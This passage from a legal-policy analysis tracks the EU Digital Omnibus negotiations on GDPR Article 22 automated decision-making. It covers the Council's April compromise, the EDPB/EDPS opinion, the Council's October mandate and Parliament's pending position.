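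This is a much smaller concession than the Commission's version. It rules out the extreme view that a bank may automate only what no human could do, which even the Working Party did not hold. A court could still treat the availability of loan officers as one reason automation was unnecessary. Recitals also carry less weight than articles because they can influence interpretation but are not binding, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains in criticising the Council's approach.

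The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, delivered a joint opinion on the package on 10 February. They are best known for opposing the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, as White recounts in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Presidency considered their opinion when it prepared its April text, but in its note it attributes the compromise on Article 22 to demands from several member states.

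*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments' ambassadors agreed a 179-page negotiating mandate on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). White's summary of the mandate covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but mentions no change to Article 22. The April compromise may therefore have survived, but this is weak evidence because a news summary can leave changes out. Anyone citing the April note as the Council's final position should first check the wording of the mandate.

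Neither the Commission's proposal nor the April compromise changes the word "solely". Both concern when an organisation may automate a decision, not how much a human must do before it stops counting as automated. The bank with the clerk would still have a reason to describe his work as human involvement, though a weaker one under the Commission's version, because the bank could more easily admit that its decisions are automated.

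#### Parliament's position

The European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own. In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept an earlier civil liberties draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That suggests some resistance to weakening Article 22, but a committee draft doesn't bind Parliament.

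Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rijo reports that the privacy organisation noyb classed 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the opposing camps were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can begin negotiating with the Council only after that, and the current Article 22 continues to apply until the two agree on a law.
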